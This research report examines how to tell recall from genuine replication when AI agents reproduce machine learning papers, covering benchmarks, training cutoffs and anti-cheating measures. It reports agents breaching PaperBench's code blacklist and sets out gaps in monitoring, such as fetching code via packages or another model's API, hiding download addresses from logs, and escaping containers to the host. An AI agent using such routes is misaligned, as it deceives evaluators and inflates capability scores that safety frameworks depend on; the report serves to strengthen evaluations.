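# Telling recall from real replication when AI agents reproduce machine learning papers

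## What it means to recall, re-run or rediscover a result

Researchers test how well AI systems can do machine learning research by asking them to reproduce published results. Unlike a fresh research question, a published result comes with an answer to mark against. But the system's training data may include the paper, and often its code as well. A system that arrives at the published number may have worked it out or recalled the solution from its training data, and the score can look the same either way.

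An agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model writes a command, the program executes it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This lets an agent install software, edit files, train a smaller model on a graphics processor (GPU) and read the logs. The transcript is the full record of the agent's messages, commands and outputs.

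*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026) set agents a typical replication task. It took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, and fixed one target result for each in advance. For one paper, which describes an efficient way to adapt a model that handles both images and text, the target was 79.42% accuracy on a public set of satellite images. The agent got the paper, links to whatever its authors had released, a budget of GPU hours and the target. It succeeded if an experiment it ran itself produced that accuracy, within a tolerance.

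Besides its own experiments, an agent can get information from three places: the materials the evaluator supplies, the internet, and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set by training. Some of the training text can be reproduced from the weights nearly word for word. The evaluator can choose the materials and cut the network connection, but has no similar way to block information from the weights. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *ReproBAIT*, where they asked agents to rebuild published AI tools for biology. They shut off the web and, in half of the runs, supplied only the paper's abstract. But they had no access to the models' training data, so they could not guarantee that the agents started without knowledge of the tools.

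### Four things a model may know about a paper

From here on, the example is an invented paper called "Late Pruning". "Late Pruning" trains a small language model on quiz questions, some of which have wrong answers. From the second pass through the training data onwards, it leaves out the tenth of the examples on which the model's error is largest. Accuracy on new questions rises from 71.2% to 74.8%, but it falls if those examples are left out from the start. The paper's code is online and does two things that the paper doesn't mention. It measures the error with dropout (randomness deliberately added during training) switched off, and it re-ranks the examples every 730 steps.

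A model may have stored the reported result, either the 74.8% figure or the finding behind it, that this kind of pruning helps late and hurts early. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) documented a real case in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, had to work out which parts of GPT-2, a small language model, are involved in completing a sentence about one person giving something to another, and what each part does. Earlier researchers had published the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude for it, with no experiment run, Claude listed the components by layer and position and described what each one does. During the task, it had not mentioned recognising anything, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's vocabulary.

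The agent may have memorized the code. For Late Pruning, it would then be able to write out the original training loop, or large pieces of it, without access to the repository. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports similar recall on that benchmark, in which models repair bugs in open-source software. For certain tasks, every frontier model OpenAI tried could reproduce either the original human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement.

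A model that hasn't memorized the code may still know the method and its undocumented details. Discussions of a paper, follow-up work and other people's reimplementations all include such details, so a model can learn the dropout setting without having seen the original file. This knowledge can help a lot. OpenAI found that models that had seen the bug-fixing problems in training were more likely to solve them, because the tests required things that the problem descriptions left out.

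Any expert, even one who has never heard of Late Pruning, knows which optimiser to try first. They also know that in a messy data set the examples with the largest error often have wrong labels, so they might well guess that removing those examples helps.

Here, recall means using information the model stored during training about a particular paper, its code or its results. General knowledge doesn't count as recall, because it is part of the skill the test is meant to measure. The boundary between the two moves over time. Dropout was once the contribution of a single research group, but an agent that uses it today is applying general knowledge.

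Undocumented details can be hard to judge, because an agent can get some of them right without recalling them. According to *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), papers routinely leave out implementation details because researchers write for their peers, not for someone rebuilding the work. Using terms taken from Collins, it sorts the missing knowledge by how it can be recovered. "Relational" knowledge is in the code of the papers that a paper cites. "Somatic" knowledge comes only from running the program and watching what happens. "Collective" knowledge consists of a research community's habits, which show up across many implementations.

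In Late Pruning, for example, an agent could discover the dropout setting by noticing that its ranking of the examples is unstable from one measurement to the next. But it could not arrive at the number 730 through cited code, debugging or convention. An agent that writes 730 unprompted has very probably seen the paper's code or something derived from it. Muthupandiyan and colleagues use a similar rule when they screen transcripts. They count several accurate, non-obvious details as clear evidence of recall, but not standard implementation choices.

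### Three claims, and the recall that spoils each

"The agent replicated the paper" can stand for three different claims about what the agent is able to do.

Re-running means executing the authors' released code and obtaining their result again. Reimplementation means writing the code from the paper's description, without using the authors' code, and running it. Rediscovery means reaching a published finding through one's own experiments without having been given the finding. In this report, "replication" covers all three. Papers use these terms inconsistently. For example, Salunkhe and colleagues use "reproduce" both for running released code and for rebuilding a method from scratch.

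| What the model has stored | "The agent can run the code" | "The agent can build the method from a description" | "The agent can find the result itself" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The reported result | Spoils the claim if the agent can hand in the number without running anything | Harmless if the number comes out of the agent's own run | Spoils the claim |
| The code | Mostly harmless, since the agent has the code anyway | Spoils the claim | Spoils the claim |
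| The method and its undocumented details | Mostly harmless | Weakens the claim where the description has gaps | Spoils the claim |
| General knowledge | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless, unless the agent guesses instead of experimenting |

An agent re-running Late Pruning already has the code, so having memorised it as well changes little. Remembering a fix could help, such as which version of a library makes the program start. Salunkhe and colleagues concede that their grading would count a memorised fix as a success, but they note that their computers seldom match the original hardware and software, so repeating a memorised setup is often not enough.

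A stored result is a bigger problem when the task requires only the number, because the agent can answer "74.8%" without starting the program. The same failure can happen without recall when the materials contain the answer. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, reviewed the transcripts of strong agents on one re-running test and found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. Among other things, they checked whether an agent could read the correct value from a file that existed before the run.

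In a reimplementation, the agent normally has the paper, which prints the 74.8%, so remembering the number gives it no advantage. The claim to have reimplemented the result depends on whether the agent's own program produced the number it reports. If the agent types out the original training loop from memory, the claim fails, because the agent has shown only that it can copy. Remembered details are harder to judge. An agent that recalls the dropout setting has still written most of the program from the paper's description, but it didn't have to work out the part that the description made difficult. How much this weakens the claim depends on how much the setting affects the result, which an evaluator could test by changing the setting and rerunning the program.

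Rediscovery is the easiest of the three claims to undermine. Suppose the agent gets only the question "When should one remove examples with a large error from training?" If the model has stored the finding, the agent can use it to decide which comparison to run and when to stop looking. If the model has stored the method or the code, the agent doesn't have to work out an experimental design, which was most of the task. General knowledge also weakens the claim, although using it is not recall. On another of their tasks, Haklay and colleagues found no sign that Claude had stored the published answer, but it could guess an explanation close to it. They note that only a few such behaviours have been studied and that the range of plausible explanations is small. If the agent could have guessed the right answer, giving that answer is weak evidence that it found anything by experiment.

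An agent does not necessarily use an answer that its model has stored. In the GPT-2 components case, the model could list the published findings on request, but the agent's account was still imperfect. When Haklay and colleagues scrambled the experimental outputs heavily enough, the agent's accuracy dropped considerably, so it was relying on the evidence at least in part. The claim that a model knows a paper and the claim that this knowledge produced a score therefore need separate evidence.

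### Where the common tests fall

*CORE-Bench* (2024) tests re-running. In its hardest version, the agent gets a paper's code, data and README file and must make the code produce the published results. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests reimplementation, since the agent gets the paper but must not look at its original code. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests rediscovery by giving the agent a research question but not the experimental design or the conclusion.

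*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) fits less neatly into the distinction between recalling, re-running and rediscovering a result. It uses 75 competitions from the data science platform Kaggle, which have no published result to match. The agent may use any method, and the benchmark compares its score with those of the human entrants. The concern is that the agent may recall the winners' methods, which many of them have described in public.

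These tasks vary widely in difficulty for current agents. On CORE-Bench, the best agent in 2024 scored 60% at the easiest level. By 2026, Nadgir and colleagues recorded 100% for the best agent on a corrected set of 39 tasks at the hardest level. Salunkhe and colleagues combined re-running and reimplementation in one benchmark, with papers that were harder to reproduce. Their best agents reproduced 41% of papers with released code, data and trained weights, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where there was no code.

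Those rates come from one run per paper, with different papers in each group, and the comparison left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost. Still, all four agents did worst where they had to write the code themselves. Part of that gap may be due to recall. A model can only have memorised code that exists, so memorised fixes would raise scores only on papers with released code. Even if recall plays no part, a high score for re-running code is poor evidence that an agent can reimplement a paper.

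### Contamination, training cutoffs and what the scores are for

Contamination occurs when a test score is higher because the test's material or solutions were in the training data. Chan and colleagues adopt a definition that adds a second part, that the inflated performance does not generalise. Recall happens in a particular run, while contamination is its effect on the score. The second part of the definition matters most to an evaluator because this effect will be absent on a paper the model has not seen.

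The simplest guard against recall is to test a model on papers published after its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If Late Pruning appeared in March 2026 and the model's cutoff is January 2026, the model is unlikely to have stored it, unless an early draft was in circulation. Newer models have later cutoffs, so a test can lose this protection. Starace and colleagues chose papers from the July 2024 meeting of ICML, another large machine learning conference. They judged that the models of early 2025 were most likely unaffected, but warned that later ones might have "internalized solutions". Wang and colleagues give GPT-5's cutoff as 30 September 2024, which is after that conference.

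These scores matter outside the research literature because AI companies may rely on them. Starace and colleagues propose PaperBench as a measure of model autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine learning research and development in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what precautions will follow. The worry is that agents able to do AI research unaided could make AI development move faster than people can assess the risks.

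That worry is about research questions whose answers nobody has published. An agent that rebuilt Late Pruning from stored code hasn't shown whether it could invent or test the next method, and a score made up of such successes would overstate AI's ability to do research.

Some direct evidence suggests that recall stops helping when a result goes beyond what has been published. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes tasks in which a model must use data to recover a hidden law that combines a published formula with further structure. How readily models could state the formula beforehand was more closely associated with recovering the published part than with recovering the whole law. In the task built on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates how much light a substance absorbs to its concentration, all fourteen models recovered the published form, but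 none recovered the full hidden law.

Recall cannot, however, explain everything agents achieve. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave groups of agents two research questions without choosing any paper for them to match. Some of the agents' findings closely matched findings that human researchers released after the models' training cutoffs. Du and Chung ran each question once and looked for matches afterwards, so their result shows that such matches can occur, but not how often.

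## Choosing papers the model is unlikely to know

An evaluator can limit recall before giving the agent any instructions by picking papers the model has had little chance to memorise, such as those that came out after its training cutoff or those whose authors never released their code. The evaluator can also use closed tools, whose source code has never left the organisation that wrote it, like the one Muthupandiyan and colleagues included in ReproBAIT.

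These choices rule out recall in different tests. If Late Pruning came out after the model's training cutoff, it suits a test of re-running, reimplementation or rediscovery. If it came out earlier but its code stayed private, it suits only a test of reimplementation, because the model can't have memorized the original code but may still know the finding. A closed tool also suits only a test of reimplementation, and a copy is less likely to have turned up online. The drawback is that the evaluator has no original program to compare with the agent's.

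### How far to trust a cutoff date

Choosing recent papers protects against recall only until models with later cutoffs appear. *SciReplicate-Bench* (2025) asks models to implement algorithms from 36 papers on language processing, all chosen from 2024 to limit the risk of leakage. GPT-5, whose knowledge cutoff is 30 September 2024, could have seen most of that year's papers. Li and colleagues sorted their papers by release date and kept the newest 40 for the test, but this also only delays the problem.

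A paper and its code can also be public well before the publication date, so that is the wrong date to check. If Late Pruning had been posted as a preprint and its repository opened six months before the conference, a model whose cutoff fell in between could have stored all of it. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), which tests whether models can work out who wrote a paper, drops papers that have an older, closely similar version on arXiv. The researchers then searched the web by title and author for 200 of the remaining papers and found a public version from before 2023 for one of them. That is reassuring about preprints, although the search could have missed a draft with a different title. It doesn't help with code, because the researchers weren't looking for repositories.

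*Reconstruction* (2026), which tests whether models can recover a paper's idea from its reference list, uses a better date. It compares the earliest date recorded in any of three bibliographic databases with each model's cutoff. A model could have seen a paper older than its cutoff, but may not have stored it. For a replication test, the evaluator should also find out when the repository became public. The commit history doesn't always show this, since authors often work in private first.

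When a developer doesn't give a model's training cutoff, *Reconstruction* estimates it by subtracting 116 days from the model's release date. That was the shortest gap between cutoff and release among the Claude, GPT and Gemini models with known dates. Using the shortest gap is cautious because it gives the latest plausible cutoff, but the result is still a guess based on other companies' schedules. For the Kimi model, the estimated cutoff is 22 March 2026, and 236 of the benchmark's 643 papers came out after that date.

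Researchers disagree on the cutoff date even for models with a stated one. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) gives April 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and May 2024 for GPT-5.3-Codex. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) gives August 2025 for both, citing Anthropic and OpenAI. The May 2024 date looks doubtful because it would put the cutoff of GPT-5.3-Codex before that of the older GPT-5. Some of the disagreement may arise because "cutoff" can mean either the last date in the training data or the last date about which the model is reliable. An evaluator worried about recall needs the last date in the training data, and should use the later reported date when in doubt.

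After the main pass over web text, developers train their models further on worked examples and practice tasks, many of them in programming. This material can be newer than the stated cutoff, and nobody outside the company can check whether it is. Choosing papers that first appeared some months after the cutoff reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### A large trial on fresh papers

In the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions challenge, held from 15 July to 2 August 2026, people used agents to reproduce new papers in bulk. The organisers, the AI platform Hugging Face and the paper-discussion site alphaXiv, wanted to cover every paper accepted to that year's ICML conference. Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, allowed them to use the authors' code if it existed and otherwise required an independent attempt. An automated judge awarded two points for fully reproducing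 or fully refuting a claim, one for doing so at toy scale, and none otherwise.

In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports that 1,221 participants published 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 papers, about 12%, as fully reproduced. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

Most of these papers were probably new to a model with a cutoff of August 2025, so recall is unlikely to explain much of the success. But the percentages are hard to interpret as a measure of agents' ability, because participants chose their own papers and agents, and several could try the same paper. Re-running code and reimplementing it both counted. Teams could also replace a paper's language model with a comparable open one, unless that model was the paper's contribution. Hugging Face required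 transcripts only from entrants for two special prizes. If a logbook has no transcript, nobody can check whether the agent wrote its code from the paper, downloaded it or remembered it.

Another drawback of new papers is that nobody may have reproduced them yet, so when an agent fails, the paper may be at fault. SAI, a group co-founded by the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, set out to test all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026. It completed 105 reproductions, according to *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Only 34 confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims, and only eight confirmed more than 80%. Common problems included missing files, broken dependencies and code that would not run.

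These low rates don't show that the remaining claims are false, because SAI's own process could also have failed. Refutations in the challenge were not always reliable either. Abid reports that some authors confirmed the errors participants had found, but that later review overturned some of the supposed refutations.

An evaluator who wants to blame failures on the agent therefore has to reproduce the papers first. The median cost of fully reproducing one paper is about $8,900, according to the same article. Reproduction also takes time, and newer models with later cutoffs come out in the meantime.

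### Comparing papers before and after the cutoff

An evaluator can run the agent on papers from both before and after the model's training cutoff. If recall is raising the score, the score should be lower on the later papers.

Alizadeh and colleagues made this comparison on 221 tasks from 54 social science papers. The agents had the original data and code, with names and other identifying details removed, and could not search the web. Claude Code scored 93.3% on tasks from before its assumed cutoff and 96.2% on tasks from after it. Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they sorted the papers by preprint date, and conclude that memorisation is unlikely to explain the results.

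This result is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true cutoff for Codex was August 2025, its "after" group includes fifteen months of papers that the model may have seen, which would make the two groups look alike whether or not recall mattered. Claude's score was also so close to 100% that recall had little room to raise it. Most importantly, the task was re-running, where memorized code gives little advantage, so finding no difference between the groups is almost no evidence about reimplementation.

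A second experiment by the same team suggests the opposite. On 28 social science papers from CORE-Bench, both agents scored 100% when they could see titles and authors' names. When the researchers removed these, Claude Code's score fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents had been using the papers' identities to retrieve answers. That may be right for Claude Code, which still completed nearly every task. But most of Codex's drop came from tasks it failed to complete, so removing the names may have made the programs harder to run.

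More generally, papers from before and after the model's training cutoff differ in more than their dates. Newer papers may be harder to reproduce, for example because they involve training larger models. They may have worse documentation, since authors often fix a repository only after users complain. A benchmark's newer papers may also come from different fields than its older ones. Any of these differences could lower the score on newer papers, and the drop could be mistaken for evidence that the model recalled the older ones.

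Differences between the groups can also hide recall. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) tests whether a language model can pick out the main results of a mathematics paper. To check for contamination, it also tests the model on 3,150 papers that appeared after the model's release. The model did better on these than on the older papers, because the data set used for the older papers omits any files that a paper's main file pulls in, which left many proofs incomplete. This defect would have hidden any gain from remembering the older papers.

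Kohler and colleagues chose their papers to avoid some of these differences. Their agents reimplement analyses from the original data and a description of the methods, without seeing the paper, its code or its results. They took ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five published before August 2025 and five after. Using a single journal should keep the field about the same in both groups, and the standard of documentation too, because the journal's data editors check that each paper's code produces its results. But with only five papers in each group, one unusual paper can shift the average a lot. Economists also tend to circulate working papers long before journal publication, so some of the later papers may have been public well before the cutoff.

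Testing a second model with a later training cutoff would help separate recall from difficulty. Suppose model A has a cutoff of January 2025 and model B has a cutoff of January 2026. Both could have seen papers from 2024, but only B could have seen papers from 2025. If A scores 50% on the 2024 papers and 40% on the 2025 papers, and B scores 70% and 60%, the newer papers are harder for both models. If B instead scores 70% on both groups, its lead over A grows from 20 points to 30 on the papers that only B could have seen. Recall would explain the larger lead, although B might also be better at harder work.

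### When the authors released no code

To build RECLAIM, Salunkhe and colleagues started with 3,414 NeurIPS 2025 papers that were also on arXiv and drew a random sample of 1,000. An AI agent identified each paper's central claim and searched for the paper's code, data and trained weights. The researchers then checked a pool of 200 papers by hand, kept 100, and sorted them into three tiers by what had been released. The 34 "Run" papers have public code, data and trained weights. The 33 "Retrain" papers come with code but no trained weights, so the agent has to train the model first. The 33 "Reimplement" papers have public data but no code.

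Salunkhe and colleagues took each paper's target number from the experiment that needs the least compute while still supporting the central claim. The agent is given the number but has to work out from the paper which settings produce it. It can use up to 96 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. A separate model then grades the run by tracing the reported number to the computation that produced it.

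| Papers reproduced | Run (34 papers) | Retrain (33 papers) | Reimplement (33 papers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 (41%) | 9 (27%) | 4 (12%) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 (26%) | 9 (27%) | 5 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 (15%) | 6 (18%) | 2 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 (9%) | 5 (15%) | 2 (6%) |

Access to code, as well as memory, could explain the fall in the best rates from 41% to 15%. On papers with released code, the agent has a link to that code, so even an agent that remembered nothing would do better there by downloading and running it. Salunkhe and colleagues found that the agent ran the authors' own main script in 58 of the 73 successful runs.

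The pattern is also less regular than it looks from the best rates. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash got worse at each step from Run to Retrain to Reimplement. In a two-proportion z-test, the difference between its Run and Reimplement rates is statistically significant (z = 2.7), but the difference between its Run and Retrain rates is not (z = 1.2). The other three agents did slightly better on Retrain papers than on Run papers.

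The tiers differ in difficulty too. The researchers estimate that the target experiment takes about 4 GPU hours for the average Run paper, 12 for a Retrain paper and 19 for a Reimplement paper. All four agents scored lower on papers that needed more computation. Salunkhe and colleagues suspect that these papers are also more complicated. A shortage of computing time doesn't explain the lower scores, because the agents rarely came close to using up their hours.

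None of this rules out recall. All four models are newer than the papers and may have trained on the released code. Memorised fixes could have inflated the scores in the Run and Retrain tiers, but we can't tell from the data by how much. An evaluator could estimate the effect better by also withholding the code from the agent on Run and Retrain papers. The agent would then face the same kind of task in every tier, and any remaining gap in scores between tiers would come from recall or from differences between the papers.

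Of the three tiers, Reimplement has the lowest risk that the model has memorized a paper's code, but the model may still recall the paper itself or someone else's attempt to implement it. "No code" means only that a search found none, so the researchers used a second model to search again for these papers' code.

Such papers are scarce. Of the 687 papers that the agent classified fully, 13% belonged in this tier. *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, found a similar share, with no released code for 13 of 100 randomly sampled empirical papers from the same conference. However, its auditing agent could locate the code behind every result it traced in only 8% of the papers. An evaluator who runs out of papers without code could therefore look for results whose code is missing from an otherwise public repository.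 The agent would have to write that code itself, and the model could not have copied it from the repository.

### Removing code one function at a time

Papers with and without code will always differ in other ways, but testing the same paper with different amounts of its code avoids that problem. Kim, Wilf and colleagues did this in *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025, later accepted at ICLR 2026) with a benchmark called AutoExperiment. They took four machine learning papers with working repositories and chose 85 functions that the experiments depend on, averaging about 26 lines each. They deleted between one and five functions at a time. The agent gets the remaining code, the command that starts the experiment, and the paper without its numerical results. It passes if all its results are within 5% of those from the original code.

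Scores fell sharply when two functions were missing instead of one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate dropped from 36.5% to 9.6%, and GPT-4o's from 35.3% to 8.5%. With five functions missing, most models passed almost no tasks. These models are now old, so their absolute scores are only of historical interest, but the pattern of decline is still relevant to recall.

If a model had memorized some whole repositories, deleting a second function should lower its score only a little, because a model that remembers one function from a repository would probably remember the next. Two independent attempts, each with a 36.5% chance of success, would both succeed about 13% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored lower than that with two functions deleted, and the same holds for the other three models. The argument is rough, since each deletion also removes clues about the other missing functions, but the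 scores provide no evidence that the models had memorized whole repositories.

Results are harder to interpret when only a single function is missing. GPT-4o did almost as well without the paper's text (34.1%) as with it (35.3%). Kim and colleagues looked at individual cases and concluded that the surrounding code often showed what the missing function had to do. A model that had memorised the function wouldn't need the paper either, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

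With four functions missing, the GPT-4o agent failed completely unless it had the paper. The conditions favored recall, because the code of all four papers was public and other researchers had already replicated each one for a reproducibility challenge. Whatever GPT-4o had stored about those papers was not enough to rebuild four functions from the remaining code alone.

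## Keeping the authors' code away from the agent

When a paper's code is public, an evaluator who wants to test reimplementation has to keep the agent from using it. The evaluator can forbid the agent to download the code and check the logs afterwards, or cut the connection to the sites that host it. PaperBench takes the first approach, while ReproBAIT cuts most of the connection.

### PaperBench's task and its 2025 scores

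Starace and colleagues built PaperBench from papers that ICML 2024 had chosen for talks or "spotlight" presentations. They left out papers whose experiments need several machines, new data from human participants or a closed model such as GPT-4. They then approached 42 authors, and the benchmark consists of papers by the 20 who agreed to help.

The agent gets the paper, a machine with one GPU, a web browser and, in the original tests, up to 12 hours. It has to write all the code for the paper's main experiments and one script that runs them. The evaluators then run that script on a fresh machine and grade the outcome.

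The agent also gets an addendum, in which the paper's authors clear up vague points and say which parts are out of scope. This makes the test fairer, because the agent has to guess fewer details that only the code would reveal. But it can also remove a way of spotting recall. If the addendum for Late Pruning mentioned that the program re-ranks the examples every 730 steps, an agent that wrote 730 might have read the number there. An evaluator could leave one or two arbitrary details that barely affect the result out of the addendum, and look for them in the agent's code.

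Each paper has a grading rubric that the agent doesn't see. The rubric is a tree of requirements that splits the replication into smaller and smaller parts. The smallest parts are items that a grader can pass or fail, 8,316 in total and between 69 and 1,963 per paper. One item, for a reinforcement learning paper, requires the code to rescale each reward to between 0 and 1 and sort it into 32 bins. Two engineers drafted each rubric and one of the paper's authors checked it, which took several weeks per paper.

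Some items cover whether the source code implements something correctly, others whether the script ran it, and others whether the output agrees with the paper. Each requirement has a weight, and the score for any part of the tree is the weighted average of the scores below it. Suppose the rubric for Late Pruning weights the method's code at 3 and the accuracy results at 1. An agent that wrote flawless code but never got it to run would score 75%.

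OpenAI's language model o3-mini does the grading. Starace and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human graders using the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and was about 0.5 for random guessing. The model scored 0.83 overall, 0.94 on items about results, and 0.72 on items about code.

In April 2025 the best agent in the main comparison, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 came second with 13.2%, and scored 24.4% in a modified setup that kept it working until its time ran out. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The participants also had to stay away from the authors' code, but they could use assistants such as ChatGPT, so their work could also have included code that a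 model had memorised.

The agents earned most of their points by writing code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.4% on the code items, 1.8% on the items about running the code and 0.7% on the items about results. Memorised code would help most on the code items, because the judge grades them by reading the source.

### How the blacklist works

PaperBench has a blacklist for each paper, containing the addresses of the authors' repository and any other replications online. Under its instructions, the agent may browse the web, but looking at the paper's code or anything else listed in blacklist.txt counts as cheating. PaperBench doesn't block these addresses, so an agent that ignores the instructions can open them.

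After the run, a program called the monitor searches the logs for every entry on the blacklist. When it finds one, it saves the entry and a few lines of the surrounding text for a person to review. This review is necessary because an address in the log doesn't prove that the agent went there. Papers often include the address of their own code, so it can appear in the log when the agent opens the paper. If the reviewer concludes that the agent used the forbidden material, the run scores zero.

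Starace and colleagues found 10 breaches in 646 runs, or 1.5%. The rate varied widely between models. Gemini 2.0 Flash accounted for six breaches, DeepSeek-R1 for three and GPT-4o for one, while o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no recorded breaches. Gemini's six breaches amount to about a tenth of its runs in the main comparison. Six of the ten breaches also occurred on the same two reinforcement learning papers, so 1.5% is not a reliable estimate for a different agent working on different papers.

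Scoring a breach as zero discourages cheating, but the average then reflects both how well the agent can reimplement papers and how often it broke the rule. The effect was small in 2025, since leaving out the six disqualified runs would only raise Gemini's average from 3.2% to roughly 3.6%. For an agent that scores 80% when it follows the rules, a breach rate of 10% would lower the average by eight points. An evaluator who wants to measure ability could repeat the disqualified runs and report the breach rate separately.

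### What a search for addresses misses

There were at least ten breaches, but there may have been more, because the monitor only detects addresses on its list. A popular repository has copies under other users' names, and people publish new replications after the evaluator draws up the list. Someone may also have pasted the central function into a blog post or a forum answer. If an agent reimplementing Late Pruning copied the training loop from such a page, the page's address would appear in the log, but the monitor would miss it because it wasn't on the list.

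An agent can also get the code without visiting a web page. Authors sometimes release their method as an installable package, and maintainers of large libraries add well-known methods. The install command contains the package's name rather than the repository's address, so a blacklist of repository addresses doesn't catch it. The agent may not realise that the package includes the method until it reads the installed files. The evaluator can add package names to the blacklist, but must first find out which packages contain the method.

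An agent could also get the authors' code from another language model. PaperBench gave its agents a key for OpenAI's models, with $1,000 of credit, because some of the papers' experiments need them. An agent could use that key to ask a model for the Late Pruning training loop. If the model had memorised the code, the agent would get it without opening a blacklisted page.

The search also depends on how much the log records. If the agent writes a program that builds an address from pieces and downloads the file without printing anything, the full address may never appear in the log. Ordinary download scripts often build addresses this way, so this can happen even when the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

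Anyone reusing the benchmark should check that their version still includes the monitor. Inspect Evals, a collection of tests for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, includes an unfinished port of Starace and colleagues' benchmark. The port uses OpenAI's instructions to the agent and provides a web browser. Its documentation lists several differences from the original but does not describe any search of the logs for forbidden addresses.

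### Blocking the network

Muthupandiyan and colleagues prevented most downloads in ReproBAIT by letting the agent's machine connect only to an approved list of addresses for installing software packages. This also blocks copies of the code on other sites that the evaluator has overlooked, which the agent could still reach under a blacklist.

An agent may still be able to get the code by installing a package. ReproBAIT's agents could install software from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and some packages there might contain the tool they had to rebuild. Muthupandiyan and colleagues addressed this with a written rule. For the task of rebuilding ProteinMPNN, which designs protein sequences, they allowed general-purpose libraries but banned the original code, anyone's reimplementation of it, trained weights and other ready-made tools for the same job. An evaluator could enforce more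 of this rule by giving the agent a private copy of the index that contains only approved packages, in versions older than the paper.

If the agent's internet connection is cut, the evaluator has to supply everything the agent would otherwise have downloaded. For ReproBAIT, that included about a million molecules for one tool and 51,000 protein structures for another. ReproBAIT covers only three tools, whereas running PaperBench the same way would mean collecting the data sets and starting models for 20 papers, and still allowing access to commercial models for the experiments that call them. The task also becomes less like normal research, because the agent can't look up documentation or read related papers.

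The block has to cover every machine the agent can control. Starace and colleagues' original PaperBench setup let agents start more containers (isolated software environments) through the host computer to test their scripts. According to the documentation for the benchmark's Inspect port, this feature also let an agent send commands directly to the host and so escape its own container. The port leaves the feature out. If an evaluator keeps it, a network limit on the agent's container may not apply to the containers the agent starts.

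Logs are still useful when the authors' code is blocked, because they record refused requests. The evaluator can count an agent's attempts to get the code and see whether it respects the rule. Because these attempts fail, they don't contaminate the score.

### Asking a model to read the logs

A text search finds only what the evaluator thought to look for. Chan and colleagues tried a broader method on MLE-bench, where winning solutions to the Kaggle competitions are often public. They gave the agents' logs and code to a language model, GPT-4o mini, and asked it whether each agent wrote its predictions by hand instead of training a model to produce them, whether it asked another language model for help, and whether it tried to get data or code by unauthorised means.

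Such a checker could in principle detect an agent copying from an unlisted blog post. Chan and colleagues ran it on every submission that would have earned a medal, and people reviewed whatever it flagged. All the alarms were false. For o1-preview, it flagged hand-written predictions in 14.1% of the medal-winning runs. Since o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of its roughly 1,200 attempts, that comes to nearly 30 false alarms. The highest rate for unauthorised access was 11.8%, for Llama 3.1 405B.

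Thirty logs are a manageable number to review. The more serious problem is that the checker never caught a real breach, so we can't tell from its results how many it would miss. People reviewed the flagged runs but not all the others, and if no agent broke the rules, even a checker that could never detect a breach would have missed nothing. An evaluator can estimate how many breaches the checker misses by telling an agent to fetch the authors' code in a few runs, mixing those logs with ordinary ones, and counting how many the checker finds.

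PaperBench's monitor, by contrast, searches for the exact text of known addresses, so it raises few kinds of false alarm but cannot recognise code copied from anywhere else. The two methods can work together, with the text search covering known addresses and the language model checking for sources that nobody listed. Less depends on either method if the network is closed from the start.

### Code the agent doesn't need to fetch

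All of these measures restrict what the agent can fetch, so they don't stop it from reproducing code the model has memorised. Suppose the model has memorised the repository for Late Pruning. The agent reads the paper and writes out the original training loop, including the re-ranking every 730 steps. It opens no forbidden page, so the monitor finds nothing, and a closed network would have made no difference. The judge finds that the code implements the method correctly and passes the items. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found signs of recall in some ReproBAIT runs, even though the agents could not reach the original code.

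In MLE-bench, Chan and colleagues forbid agents to write predictions from their own knowledge, partly because a model may have memorised the correct labels. In early experiments, the GPT-4 base model could continue Kaggle's well-known Titanic passenger data set for several rows after seeing the first few. The log checker can enforce this rule because predictions typed by hand are visible in the log. A similar check would not work for reimplementation, because the agent is supposed to type out code whether it works from the paper or from memory.

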